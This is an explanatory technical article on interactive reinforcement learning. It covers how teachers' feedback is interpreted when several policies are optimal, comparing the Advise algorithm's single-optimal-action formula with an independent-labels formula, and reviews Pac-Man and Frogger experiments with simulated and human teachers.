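# When a teacher accepts several behaviours and the learner assumes one optimal policy

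## How a learner is taught, and when several policies are optimal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person, the teacher, watches and helps, for instance by saying "right" or "wrong" after an action. Most tasks worth teaching have more than one good solution, and the teacher will often approve of any of them. A policy is a rule that determines which action to take, or with what probability, in each situation. Many learning algorithms assume that the teacher has exactly one policy in mind, and so do many of the programs that researchers use in place of human teachers. When this assumption is false, a learner can discard good behaviour or mistake a sensible teacher for an erratic one.

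### Q-values on a nine-cell grid

The usual mathematical model of the learner's task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state's probability depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor gives later rewards less weight, so a reward on the fourth move is multiplied by γ³. The return is the discounted sum of rewards, and the learner tries to maximise the expected return.

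For example, a learner starts in the bottom-left cell of a three-by-three grid. It can move up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it walks into a wall. Entering the top-right cell earns 10 and ends the episode. Other moves earn nothing, and γ is 0.9. The shortest route takes four moves, so the best return from the start is 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29.

The optimal Q-value of an action, written Q\*(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and behaving as well as possible from then on:

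Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V\* of the next state), where V\*(s) is the largest Q\*(s, a) available in s.

Moving up from the start leads to a cell three moves from the goal, which is worth 8.1, so the Q-value of "up" is 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. Moving right leads to a different cell that is also three moves from the goal, so the Q-value of "right" is also 7.29. "Left" and "down" run into walls and waste a move, so each has a Q-value of 6.56.

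An optimal action is one with the highest Q-value in its state, and here there are two. The same tie occurs in four of the eight cells where the learner has a choice. A policy that picks one action per cell can settle each tie either way, so this grid has 2⁴ = 16 optimal policies. They all have the same return from every cell, given by the unique optimal value function V\*. Sahni, Harrison and colleagues note in their definition of the optimal policy, in *Policy Shaping from Simulated Critique in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies*, that it "does not have to be unique".

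It is easy to forget that several policies can be optimal, because an old theorem guarantees that at least one optimal policy picks a single action per state. Anyone who needs an optimal policy can compute one, store it and forget that the computation broke ties between equally good actions.

Ties between optimal actions do no harm to a learner whose only objective is return. If γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, any mixture of optimal actions is itself optimal. If the learner switches among optimal actions for n moves and then follows one fixed optimal policy, every move is optimal, so the expected return is still V\*. If it instead keeps mixing after move n, only later rewards can change, and their effect on the return is scaled by γⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows.

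### What a teacher can tell the learner

Evaluative feedback is a judgement of what the learner has just done. It can be "right" or "wrong", or a score, such as the ratings from 1 to 10 in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025). A demonstration is an example of good behaviour that the teacher produces without reference to any particular attempt by the learner. In a correction, the teacher starts from an attempt and improves it, perhaps by pushing a robot's arm to a better position. In a comparison, the teacher judges which of two pieces of behaviour is better. Comparisons dominate the training of language models so much that people often treat "human feedback" and "human preferences" as synonyms, as Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*.

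These forms differ in how far they allow for several good answers. A teacher who says "right" to one action can later say "right" to another in the same state. A demonstration shows one route and gives no information about the others. A comparison forces a ranking unless the teacher may call the two options equal.

The learner still has to interpret the label. One approach converts "right" into a reward of +1 and "wrong" into −1. *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) instead proposes using the label as direct evidence about which actions are right. It describes the teacher with two numbers. Consistency, C, is the probability that a piece of feedback agrees with what is optimal; at 0.5 the feedback carries no information. Likelihood, L, is the probability that the teacher gives any feedback after an action.

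They explain why C might be below 1 by supposing that the person knows the right answer but noise in the channel garbles it. That describes a slip of the finger, but not a teacher who departs from the reference policy because she is approving a different and equally good action.

### Why researchers simulate the teacher

Experimenters can't set C and L when the teachers are real people. In 2006 Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to train a virtual robot to bake a cake by sending it positive and negative messages. They gave 0.77 rewards per action on average, and the ratio rose over the first three quarters of training. About 70% of the rewards were positive, and this bias appeared well before the robot was behaving correctly. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray that was still on the shelf, which makes sense only as a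 hint about what to do next, although the instructions had described the messages as feedback.

A simulated teacher, or oracle, avoids all this. It is a program that gives feedback in place of a person, usually based on a policy computed beforehand. It responds with probability L, and its label is correct with probability C. This let Griffith and colleagues test perfect feedback, feedback after only one action in ten, and feedback that was right only 55% of the time. Each of their learning curves averages 500 runs of 300 episodes, or 150,000 games, which is too many for a volunteer to supervise.

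Papers most often cite cost as the reason for using a simulated teacher, or oracle, instead of people, but the statistical reasons seem at least as good. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) points out that user studies are hard to repeat because participants tire and learn as they go. With only a few participants, chance can also produce a false result, which *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) gives as one reason for using an oracle. *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) adds that an oracle makes comparisons between methods fairer. Its oracle compares the learner's action with a reference policy, so no algorithm does worse because its trainer was distracted.

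Comparing the learner's actions with a single reference policy can produce wrong feedback when two actions are equally optimal. If an oracle uses a stored policy to give advice, it can recommend one of the tied actions and be correct. The advice would also count as accurate in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which defines accuracy as the probability that the advice is optimal for the current state. But if the oracle uses the same policy to judge actions, and rejects any it would not have recommended, it wrongly rejects the other tied action. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) uses one list of advised actions for two learners. One receives the advice itself, and the other receives critique that is positive if it took the advised action and negative otherwise. In a task with ties, this critique would be negative whenever the learner took an optimal action other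 than the advised one.

Simulated comparisons can also avoid the issue by leaving out pairs whose returns are close together. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues do this when they generate their data, although their definition of a comparison allows "equal" as an answer.

### Acceptable is not the same as optimal

The decision process determines which actions are optimal. An action is acceptable if the teacher would approve of it, whether or not it is optimal. The sets of optimal and acceptable actions overlap but are not identical.

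A teacher may have good reasons to approve of more than the single best action. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, discuss systems that recommend treatments to doctors, where the top few options may differ too little to matter medically, or the data may be too limited to establish which is best. A teacher may also reject an action that is optimal under the reward. If the reward records only survival, two doses of a drug can score equally even though one has severe side effects. Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, use this case to argue for offering clinicians a set of near-equivalent actions.

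A learner can safely mix optimal actions, as shown above, but mixing acceptable ones may not be safe. For example, a corridor has five cells in a row, numbered 1 to 5, with an exit at each end. Leaving by either exit earns 10, and γ is again 0.9. The teacher does not mind which exit the learner uses, so she approves any step toward either one. Every step in the corridor leads toward one of the exits, so she approves them all. A learner that only does what earns approval can therefore walk back and forth between cells 2 and 3 forever, for a return of zero.

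Each of her verdicts is defensible on its own, and the pacing comes from combining steps that belong to different plans. Walking right from cell 2 is the start of a reasonable plan to leave by the right-hand exit, but it is not optimal, because its Q-value is 7.29 and walking left has a Q-value of 9. A teacher who approved only optimal actions would approve "left" in cells 1 and 2, "right" in cells 4 and 5, and both in the middle cell. A learner could mix those approvals freely, because whichever way it left the middle cell, it would keep going in that direction.

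This can happen even when the teacher is not lax. If the learner steps away from the nearer exit and then behaves optimally, it arrives two moves later and its return is multiplied by 0.81. A teacher who assumes optimal behaviour afterwards and accepts any action within 20% of the best will therefore accept every step in the corridor. Tang and colleagues identify the general problem with the obvious rule for building a set of near-optimal actions, which is to include every action with Q\*(s, a) ≥ (1 − ζ)V\*(s), where ζ is the tolerated loss. Q\* assumes optimal behaviour after the action, but someone choosing from the set may use up the tolerance again at each later step.

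Their remedy, which they take from earlier work by Fard and Pineau, is to value a set of allowed actions by the worst choices it permits:

V(s) is the smallest Q(s, a) among the allowed actions, where Q is computed assuming that later choices are also the worst allowed ones.

By that standard, the corridor teacher's approvals are worth nothing, since they permit pacing. Loops make the failure extreme, but tolerances can also conflict without them. Milani Fard and Pineau give a small example with a 5% tolerance in which two sets of allowed actions each pass the worst-case test but their union fails it.

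In the corridor, the guarantee for optimal actions depends on the discount, or something like it, such as a penalty for each move. If γ = 1, an exit in a thousand moves' time is worth as much as an exit now. Every step then ties for the highest Q-value, so a learner can pace for ever while taking only optimal steps. Turning approval into reward does not prevent this either. If each approved step earns +1 and there is no other reward, then with γ = 0.9 pacing for ever earns 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while leaving from the middle cell earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

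### How many answers each side has in mind

Whether teaching goes wrong depends on the combination of teacher and learner. A single-policy teacher approves only actions that match one fixed policy and rejects all others, "whether optimal or not", as Sahni and colleagues put it. An all-policy teacher approves every optimal action and rejects the rest. Human teachers may be less strict than either. A one-answer learner assumes that exactly one action per state is correct, while a learner that treats feedback as set-valued assumes that a state can have several acceptable actions.

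| | Learner expects one right answer | Learner expects that several may be right |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher approves one policy** | The assumptions match. The learner acquires the teacher's policy, and equally good alternatives count as mistakes. | The learner takes the rejection of an equally good action at face value and drops it from the set. |
| **Teacher approves many** | Approval of one action counts against the others, and a tolerant teacher can look inconsistent. | The assumptions match. The learner keeps its options, but must avoid mixing plans that do not combine. |

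Two things can go wrong, and either can happen without the other. The first is that a single-policy teacher punishes good actions. The nine-cell grid has 32 pairs of cell and action, of which 12 are optimal. A single-policy teacher approves eight of those and rejects four, so its labels are right for 87.5% of all pairs but wrong for a third of the optimal ones. The teacher is therefore least reliable once the learner has stopped making real mistakes. The errors don't average out as channel noise would, because the same good action is labelled "wrong" every time. The learner can still reach an optimal policy in this grid, though a good part of the feedback works against it. *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) attributes an oracle's poor performance relative to a human trainer to this problem. The oracle knew one of many winning policies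 and gave negative critique to moves that belonged to the others.

The other failure is the learner's, and it can occur even when the teacher makes no errors. Suppose an all-policy teacher watches the learner in the start cell and approves "up" three times and "right" three times. A learner that allows for several answers grows confident in both. A one-answer learner must divide a total probability of one among the actions, so whatever it adds to one action it takes from another. Griffith and colleagues build this competition into their algorithm, Advise. The learner is evenly split after six approvals, and would still be after sixty if they were equally divided. If it happens to try "up" more often, it comes to favour "up", although the teacher has never expressed a preference. In this grid the confusion is harmless, since both moves are optimal. It does harm when the learner is also estimating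 how far to trust the teacher, because praise for two rival actions then looks like a contradiction, and the learner discounts her advice in the cells where only one move is optimal.

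## A learner that assumes one right action per state

Griffith and colleagues derive two formulas for interpreting a teacher's labels, one for when any number of actions in a state can be optimal and one for when exactly one is. Their algorithm, Advise, uses the second. Both formulas use the same labels and the same estimate of the teacher's consistency, so any difference in their results comes from the assumption that each state has only one optimal action.

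### Turning labels into probabilities

For each action in each state, the learner computes Δ, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. An action with four "right" labels and one "wrong" label has Δ = 3, and so does an action with thirteen "right" and ten "wrong". The total number of labels adds no further information as long as every label is an independent judgement with the same consistency, C.

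A label is correct with probability C whether or not the action is optimal, so each "right" multiplies the odds that the action is optimal by C/(1 − C), and each "wrong" divides them by the same factor. At C = 0.8 the factor is 4. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives Equation 1:

P(a is optimal) = C^Δ(a) / (C^Δ(a) + (1 − C)^Δ(a))

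The formula uses only the labels for action a. Griffith and colleagues justify this by noting that a person may know several optimal actions in a state, in which case the learner can't infer anything about one action from her labels for another.

They then add an assumption: the person knows only one optimal action in each state, and that is the one she means to communicate. With four actions, this cuts the number of possibilities from sixteen (each action may be optimal or not) to four. For a to be the single optimal action, its own labels have to fit an optimal action and the labels on every other action have to fit a bad one. That gives Equation 2:

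weight of a = C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over all the other actions)

Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights turns them into probabilities. For example, suppose C = 0.8 and the teacher has called action a "right" three times, called action b "right" once, and not yet labelled c or d.

| Action | Δ | Equation 1 | Equation 2, weight | Equation 2, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 0.98 | 0.1024 | 0.91 |
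| b | 1 | 0.80 | 0.0064 | 0.06 |
| c | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0016 | 0.01 |
| d | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0016 | 0.01 |

Action b received only one label, an approval. Under Equation 1, that label raised b's probability from 0.50 to 0.80. Under Equation 2, b's probability fell from 0.25, the starting value for every action, to 0.06, because each approval of a also counts as evidence against b. The Equation 1 column adds up to 2.78. It can exceed 1 because its four entries are probabilities for separate yes-or-no questions, and several of the answers can be yes.

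### Combining the labels with reward

The learner also uses the game's own reward, through Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution over each Q-value instead of a single estimate. To get a policy, the learner runs many rounds, drawing one value for each action from these distributions in each round. An action's probability is the share of rounds in which its value was highest. Advise multiplies this probability by the one from Equation 2 for each action, then rescales the products to add up to one.

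In the paper's reviews, which the conference published, an anonymous reviewer objected that multiplication gives both sources equal weight even if one is less reliable. Griffith and colleagues answered in a published reply that the distributions already account for reliability, and the formula supports this. At C = 0.8, three approvals favour an action over an unlabelled one by 64 to 1. At C = 0.55, they favour it by less than 2 to 1, so the product stays close to what the learner would have done without a teacher.

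The choice of equation in the product can change which action the learner favours. Suppose that in the example above the learner's experience of reward favours b, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 for the four actions. Multiplying by Equation 2 gives probabilities of 0.83 for a and 0.16 for b, while multiplying by Equation 1 gives 0.25 for a and 0.62 for b. If a and b are both optimal, both equations favour an optimal action. But if a is only acceptable and b is better, the learner's experience decides between the two approved actions under Equation 1, while under Equation 2 a's two additional labels outweigh that experience.

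### How a small lead becomes a strong preference

Dividing the Equation 2 weight of one action by that of another cancels everything except their own counts:

odds of a against b = (C / (1 − C))^(Δ(a) − Δ(b))

In the example the counts differ by two, so the odds are 4² = 16 to 1. If the teacher had approved a ten times and b six times, the odds would be 4⁴ = 256 to 1 in favour of a. Few people would conclude from those counts that b was almost certainly wrong, and Equation 1 gives both actions a probability above 0.999.

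As in the nine-cell grid, such a gap may reflect only which action the learner happened to try more often. Under Equation 2, the gap also tends to grow. Suppose a and b are equally good, the reward doesn't favour either, and the teacher approves whichever one the learner takes. The learner is equally likely to choose either at first. The approval makes the chosen action four times as likely as the other, so the learner probably picks it again and gets another approval. If the learner draws its actions from this policy and the teacher labels every one, the action she approves first stays ahead permanently about 79% of the time. In the remaining cases, the other action may take the lead, but one of the two eventually gets nearly all the probability.

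The effect grows with the learner's trust in the teacher. A lead of two labels gives odds of about 1.5 to 1 at C = 0.55, 16 to 1 at C = 0.8 and 361 to 1 at C = 0.95. If C is exactly 1 and two actions in the same state have one approval each, the formula fails because every action's weight contains a factor of zero. Under this model, a flawless teacher cannot approve two actions in the same state. Griffith and colleagues define C as strictly between 0 and 1 but list tests at 1.0, so their code presumably uses a value just below 1.

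Like Advise, the SABL algorithm that Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues present in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* assumes that the trainer has one target action for each observation. SABL starts with equal probabilities, multiplies them after every label and rescales them to add up to one. For an explicit "right" or "wrong", this is the same calculation as Equation 2, with SABL's error rate in place of 1 − C. Unlike Advise, SABL can also treat silence as a label if its model of the trainer includes a tendency to withhold one kind of feedback.

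Volunteers tested SABL by teaching an animated dog to run toward rats that approached a cornfield from one of four sides. Each rat had one correct response, as SABL assumes. In the first study, SABL learned the full task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two learners that treated the labels as numerical reward. This is decent evidence that treating labels as statements about a policy works with real trainers, but it doesn't show how SABL handles states with several acceptable actions, because the task had none.

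Several later methods keep the assumption or something close to it. *FRESH* (2020) lets the operator call any action good or bad but assumes that exactly one action is best in each state. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, keep Equation 2 and extend it to several trainers, estimating C for each during learning. They set out to remove the two major limitations they see in Advise, the need to know C beforehand and the restriction to one trainer.

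*Teaching RL Agents to Act Better* (2025) replaces the teacher with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and here recommends a single action for a state. The training objective pushes the learner's policy toward the recommended action, except when the learner already assigns that action the highest value. Without this exception, according to the paper, too much probability would concentrate on the recommended action and learning would become unstable. Equation 2 has no such exception, and its odds grow with every approval of the leading action.

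### How the tests protected the assumption

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two video games. In Pac-Man, on a five-by-five grid, the learner has to eat two food pellets and avoid a ghost. In Frogger, on a four-by-four grid, it has to cross a road with two cars and two water hazards. Winning adds 500 points, losing subtracts 500, and every time step subtracts 1. In Pac-Man, each pellet also adds 10.

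Both games have states with several optimal actions. To build the oracle, a person labelled each state's optimal actions by hand. Where a state had more than one, the experimenters kept one and changed the game's reward to subtract an extra 10 points for taking any of the others. They say they did this to preserve the assumption that only one action is optimal.

A penalty of 10 is enough to change how the actions rank, even though the prize is 500. Frogger lets the frog stay in place. With the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, waiting one turn lowers the frog's score by at most about 6 points, 1 for the time step and up to 5 because the prize comes later. So in the altered game, a frog that took a penalised action would score worse than one that first waited a turn, provided that the cars' new positions left the waiting frog no worse off. The original game did not distinguish between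 the penalised action and the one the experimenters kept.

After this change, the oracle is right to reject the extra actions, and its labels have exactly the consistency that the experimenters chose. This allows a clean test of how the algorithm handles noise and missing labels. But it also removes the case where Equations 1 and 2 would give different results for a good teacher, so the results can't show what Advise does when two actions are equally good and the teacher approves both.

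Labelling by hand was no longer practical for a larger version of Frogger, with a six-by-six grid and four cars, because the oracle had to cover 33,360 states. Griffith and colleagues ran Bayesian Q-learning for 50,000 episodes, repeated this 500 times, and took the action with the highest value in each state. Two equally good actions will almost never get the same estimated value, so small errors in the estimates decide which one the oracle approves. Griffith and colleagues don't mention a penalty on the other actions when they describe this oracle. If they left the reward unchanged, the teacher in the larger game approved a single policy and usually rejected good alternatives.

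Advise still learned faster than the unaided learner there. This is unsurprising because the oracle treated only one action per state as right, just as the learner assumed.

### What the tests found

The experiments compared Advise with three methods that first convert a label into a number. Reward Shaping adds the number to the game's reward. Action Biasing instead adds it to an action's estimated value when the learner chooses what to do. Control Sharing sometimes picks the action with the best feedback in place of the learner's own choice. The table gives two of the four feedback conditions: perfect feedback after every action, and feedback after half the actions that is right 80% of the time. Each score is the gain in cumulative reward over the unaided learner, as a share of the maximum possible. A negative score means the feedback made learning worse.

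| Method | Pac-Man, perfect feedback | Frogger, perfect feedback | Pac-Man, L = 0.5, C = 0.8 | Frogger, L = 0.5, C = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action Biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Reward Shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Control Sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

Advise clearly outperformed the other methods in both games when feedback was perfect. With the more realistic feedback, it performed best in Frogger but worse than Action Biasing and Reward Shaping in Pac-Man.

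The other two conditions were correct but rare feedback (L = 0.1, C = 1.0) and constant but barely informative feedback (L = 1.0, C = 0.55). Advise scored −0.01 and 0.02 in one and 0.21 and 0.16 in the other, but the published table is unclear about which is which, because the two column headings contradict the settings printed beneath them. The near-zero scores probably belong to C = 0.55, because they are in the same column as the rival methods' worst losses, which Griffith and colleagues blame on low consistency. Labels at C = 0.55 also carry so little information that a method that weighs them properly should gain little. Control Sharing scored −2.87 in Pac-Man in that column, so Advise did well to avoid harm.

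Some of Advise's advantage comes from the set-up. Advise received the true value of C, while the experimenters tuned the other methods by hand for perfect feedback and kept those settings throughout. They acknowledge that different values might have worked better in other conditions. The altered reward may also have favoured Advise over Action Biasing. Action Biasing gives each approved action its own bonus without reducing the bonus for any other, so it can handle a teacher who approves two actions, but the experiments never included such a teacher.

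Griffith and colleagues also tested Advise with the wrong value of C. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 wasted nearly all the feedback, while an estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in both games. They warn that overestimating C can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare, and recommend using the closest overestimate available. With a tolerant teacher, a higher estimate of C also magnifies any accidental lead of one good action over another, which is a further reason for caution.

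None of this involved a human teacher. The oracle's mistakes were independent of one another, it always labelled the action just taken, and its consistency never changed. Griffith and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They leave how to work out which action a person's label refers to for later, and say that a fixed C may not be enough for real people.

One reviewer pointed out that people can be inconsistent on purpose. To teach a rat to pull a chain, a trainer first rewards it for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, cites later work by MacGlashan and colleagues that found more generally that trainers judge an action against the learner's current behaviour, so they can praise an action in a beginner that they would not praise in an expert.

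Griffith and colleagues replied that the labels guide exploration, and that what the learner has meanwhile learned from reward should produce the right behaviour once the feedback stops. But the counts in Equation 2 do not decay over time. Suppose the trainer approves touching the chain ten times and then stops giving feedback on it. At C = 0.8, touching keeps odds of about a million to one over any action without labels, and pulling needs ten approvals to match it. Under Equation 1, a single approval would bring pulling to 0.80, against almost 1 for touching, and the reward could easily make up the difference.

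### The objection to a single optimal action, and the reply

The same reviewer, who called the paper excellent, found the assumption that people know only one optimal action "a bit too strong". The reviewer asked what would happen without it, and whether performance would suffer if a teacher alternated between two optimal actions. Another reviewer noticed that the paper derives Equation 1 by treating the labels on different actions as independent, then drops that assumption for Equation 2. That reviewer also regretted that the paper left the case of several optimal actions for future work.

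Griffith and colleagues replied that Advise can work with either assumption, and gave three reasons for choosing the stricter one. The first is that the learner gets more from each label, since "a yes to one action is a no to other actions". The gain is indeed large. With four actions and C = 0.8, a single approval raises an action's probability from 0.25 to 0.57 under Equation 2, but only to 0.35 under Equation 1, rescaled to add up to one. More approvals of the same action don't help much under Equation 1. Before rescaling, an unlabelled action stays at 0.50 and the approved one can't exceed 1, so approval alone can't favour it by more than 2 to 1. With three unlabelled alternatives, its probability can't exceed 0.40 unless the learner also has some "wrong" labels on the alternatives or evidence from reward.

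The learner gets less information from each label with Equation 1 than with Equation 2, which matters when labels are scarce. But the extra information in Equation 2 comes from treating every "yes" to action a as a "no" to action b, which is wrong if b is also optimal.

Their second reason is that if the teacher approves several actions, those actions will still become more likely than the bad ones, only more slowly. The formula gives this result when the approvals are evenly divided. Six approvals for one action make it 4⁶, or 4,096, times as likely as an unlabelled action. If the six are split evenly between two actions, each is 64 times as likely as an unlabelled action and has a probability of 0.49, which leaves about 0.02 for all the other actions.

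If the approvals are split unevenly, with five for a, one for b and none for the other two actions, the probabilities are 0.994 for a, 0.004 for b and 0.001 for each of the others. Action b is four times as likely as an unlabelled one, as stated in the reply, but going by the labels alone, the learner would try it only about once in 260 visits to the state. Any later approvals that might restore b would therefore be slow to arrive, and a single mistaken "right" on c would make c as likely as b. The reviewer had asked about a teacher who switches between two good actions. The reply compares each good action with the bad ones, but doesn't address how the two good actions compete with each other.

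The third reason is a prediction that even when several actions are optimal, a person would choose one of them far more often than the others. This is more plausible than the paper's assumption that the person knows only one optimal action. Someone who walks to work may know three equally short routes and nearly always take the same one.

But in Advise the learner chooses the action and the teacher judges it. The walker's own strong habit is no reason to think she would say "wrong" to a companion who set off along one of the other routes. If she approves, Equation 2 counts her approval against her favourite route, and it counts every approval of the favourite against the alternative. The prediction would be more relevant if she were giving demonstrations or advice, where she picks the action herself. For evaluative feedback it needed a test with people. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*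 (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) reported one, but its learner used Equation 1.

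## Pac-Man experiments in which people taught better than a computed expert

Under Equation 1, a learner scores each action from that action's own labels, so it can benefit from a teacher who approves more than one move in a state. Cederborg and colleagues tested such a learner with 26 volunteers and with an oracle computed from a policy that always won. On both test boards, the learner did better with the people's labels than with the oracle's. Cederborg and colleagues had expected people to be useful teachers, but not as good as the oracle. Sahni and colleagues later listed some reasons to expect people to do worse: they judge moves they imagine the learner is about to make, press the wrong button and look away from the screen.

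### The same recorded games for every teacher

The game was a version of Pac-Man with Griffith and colleagues' scoring, in which a win adds 500 points. The ghost runs straight along corridors, picks a random direction where it has a choice, and never turns back onto the square it just left.

The volunteers judged five-minute recordings of games rather than training a learner live. The experimenters had played these games, some of which ended in a win and others in death. Pac-Man paused briefly after each move, and the volunteer could press one key for "correct action" or another for "bad action". The volunteers and the oracle all judged the same moves in the same states. With a live learner, one teacher might happen to see more useful situations than another, and the scores would partly reflect that luck.

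Each volunteer first played the game for five minutes and judged a practice recording, which the experimenters left out of the analysis. The volunteer then judged one recording for each of two test boards, numbered 2 and 3.

The experimenters gave each teacher's labels to new learners as a fixed set before the first game. The learner used Q-learning, which estimates Q-values from the rewards the learner collects. It multiplied the action probabilities from its Q-values by those from the labels, as Advise does, but used Equation 1 instead of Equation 2. C was 0.7 for every teacher, human or not, so one "correct" raised an action's probability from 0.5 to 0.7 and one "bad" lowered it to 0.3.

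On these boards, Q-learning eventually finds an optimal policy even without a teacher, so the final score would not separate good teachers from bad ones. Cederborg and colleagues instead measured the expected score of the learner's current best policy and averaged it over 1,000 games of learning. A high average means the learner became good early.

### An oracle built from one winning policy

To build the oracle, the experimenters ran Q-learning until it produced a policy that always won. The oracle labelled a recorded move "correct" if this policy would have made the same move, and "bad" if not.

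The oracle gave no label if the combination of state and move had never come up while Q-learning was finding the policy. Such gaps are normal, because a good policy can avoid whole regions of a board, and Q-learning can find that policy without learning what to do there. But the recordings followed the experimenters' own play, which could enter those regions. How often the oracle gave no label therefore depended on how much their play overlapped with its training, and Cederborg and colleagues don't report a figure.

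A policy that always wins also may not be optimal, since a win that takes five extra steps scores five points less. The moves the oracle rejected could have been worse than its own, equally good or slightly better.

### What the learner scored with each teacher

The table gives the average scores, with the gain over learning without a teacher in brackets. The last two rows come from later in each session, when the volunteers judged the same moves again under new instructions.

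| Teacher | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 (18) | 372 (18) |
| People, open-ended instructions | 462 (36) | 413 (59) |
| People, "correct" only for the best action | 447 (21) | 371 (17) |
| People, "correct" for reasonably good play | 459 (33) | 410 (56) |

With open-ended instructions, people's labels helped twice as much as the oracle's on board 2 and more than three times as much on board 3. The difference in play was still modest. A win is worth about 1,000 points more than a loss, so people's lead over the oracle was equivalent to about 18 extra wins in 1,000 games on board 2 and 41 on board 3.

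Cederborg and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals on the two boards of about ±1 and ±4 points for the people and ±2 and ±5 for the oracle. The intervals for the people are too narrow to show how other volunteers would do, because the calculation treats 780 learning runs as independent when they used only 26 people's labels, with 30 runs per person. Even if all the variation between runs came from differences between teachers, the intervals would widen only to about ±6 and ±22, and the people would still be ahead of the oracle on both boards.

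The oracle's intervals have a different weakness, because all 100 runs on each board used labels from the same winning policy. They measure how much chance affected the learner, but not how well another winning policy would have taught it.

### Good moves with bad labels

Cederborg and colleagues found "clearly bad feedback" among the oracle's labels in a number of states. The oracle had rejected moves from one way of winning because its own policy won in another way. But when only one move would escape the ghost, the winning policy made that move, so the oracle correctly approved it and rejected the others. It also never approved a step into the ghost. Correct labels in these high-stakes states would explain how the oracle could misjudge good moves elsewhere and still be better than no teacher.

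A wrong rejection can leave the learner worse off than having no teacher, as an example with a single state shows. Suppose that two of the four available moves are good, the recorded player made one of them, and the learner's Q-values don't yet favour any move. Without labels, the learner makes a good move half the time. If a person approves the recorded move, the rate rises to 55%. If the oracle rejects that move because its own policy chooses the other good one, the rate falls to 44%.

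The oracle would have approved its own choice, but the recording doesn't show that move, so it never gets a label. Under Equation 1, the learner can't use the rejection to distinguish between the other moves. It lowers the probability of the recorded move and raises the probability of all three others, two of which are bad.

Repeated rejections make this worse. If the recorded player opens five games with the same good move and the oracle rejects it every time, Equation 1 gives that move a probability of 0.014, about 35 times lower than a move without labels. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but a single-policy oracle always repeats the same error. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the assumption is only an approximation for people, since someone who misjudges a move once may well misjudge it again.

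In this experiment, a tolerant teacher only had to approve whichever good move the recorded player had made, so she didn't have to approve two different moves in the same state. Cederborg and colleagues don't report how many states appeared with two different good moves. Their result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when approvals for different moves build up in one state, which is where Equations 1 and 2 differ most.

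### Stricter and looser instructions

After the two test recordings, the experimenters told the volunteers that the study was really about how Pac-Man should handle moves without feedback. They then gave different instructions to two groups of 13, which they had chosen to be similar in playing skill, amount of feedback and amount of positive feedback.

The first group of volunteers heard that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had not made a mistake. They were to press "bad" whenever Pac-Man could have done better and "correct" only when they were sure it had taken the best action. They could stay silent when it played reasonably well.

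The second group was told that Pac-Man would take silence to mean that it could have done better. These volunteers were asked to press "correct" when it played reasonably well and "bad" only when it had clearly made a serious mistake. They could stay silent when it played poorly.

Both groups then judged the earlier moves again. The experimenters had mirrored the recordings from left to right so that people wouldn't recognise them.

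The strict group's labels helped the learner about as much as the oracle's did, producing scores of 447 and 371. The lenient group's scores, 459 and 410, were close to those under the open-ended instructions. Tiredness is unlikely to explain the strict group's results, since the lenient group judged its recordings at the same point in the session.

These results suggest that people who approve only the best move teach no better than a single-policy oracle, but they don't establish it, because the instructions changed the standard for "correct", the standard for "bad" and the meaning of silence all at once. Under the strict instruction, a reasonably good move could get silence instead of approval. The learner seems to have ignored silence in the runs that were used for the table's scores, so those approvals would have been lost. The strict group may have taught worse because it approved fewer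 acceptable moves, rejected more of them, or both.

The difference between the groups is also uncertain because each had only 13 people. If all the variation between runs came from differences between teachers, the gap between the groups would be less than two standard errors on both boards.

A cleaner test of tolerance would have the teacher label every move, so they are never silent, and would vary only whether they approve every winning route or just one.

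### What a teacher's silence means

Volunteers given the open-ended instructions weren't told how Pac-Man would interpret silence. Across the experiment, people stayed silent 30% of the time on average. Cederborg and colleagues compared learners that ignored silence, counted it as "correct" or counted it as "bad". Counting silence as "correct" improved the scores, significantly so on board 3. It also worked better than counting silence as "bad" for labels from the lenient group, who had been told that Pac-Man would take silence as criticism.

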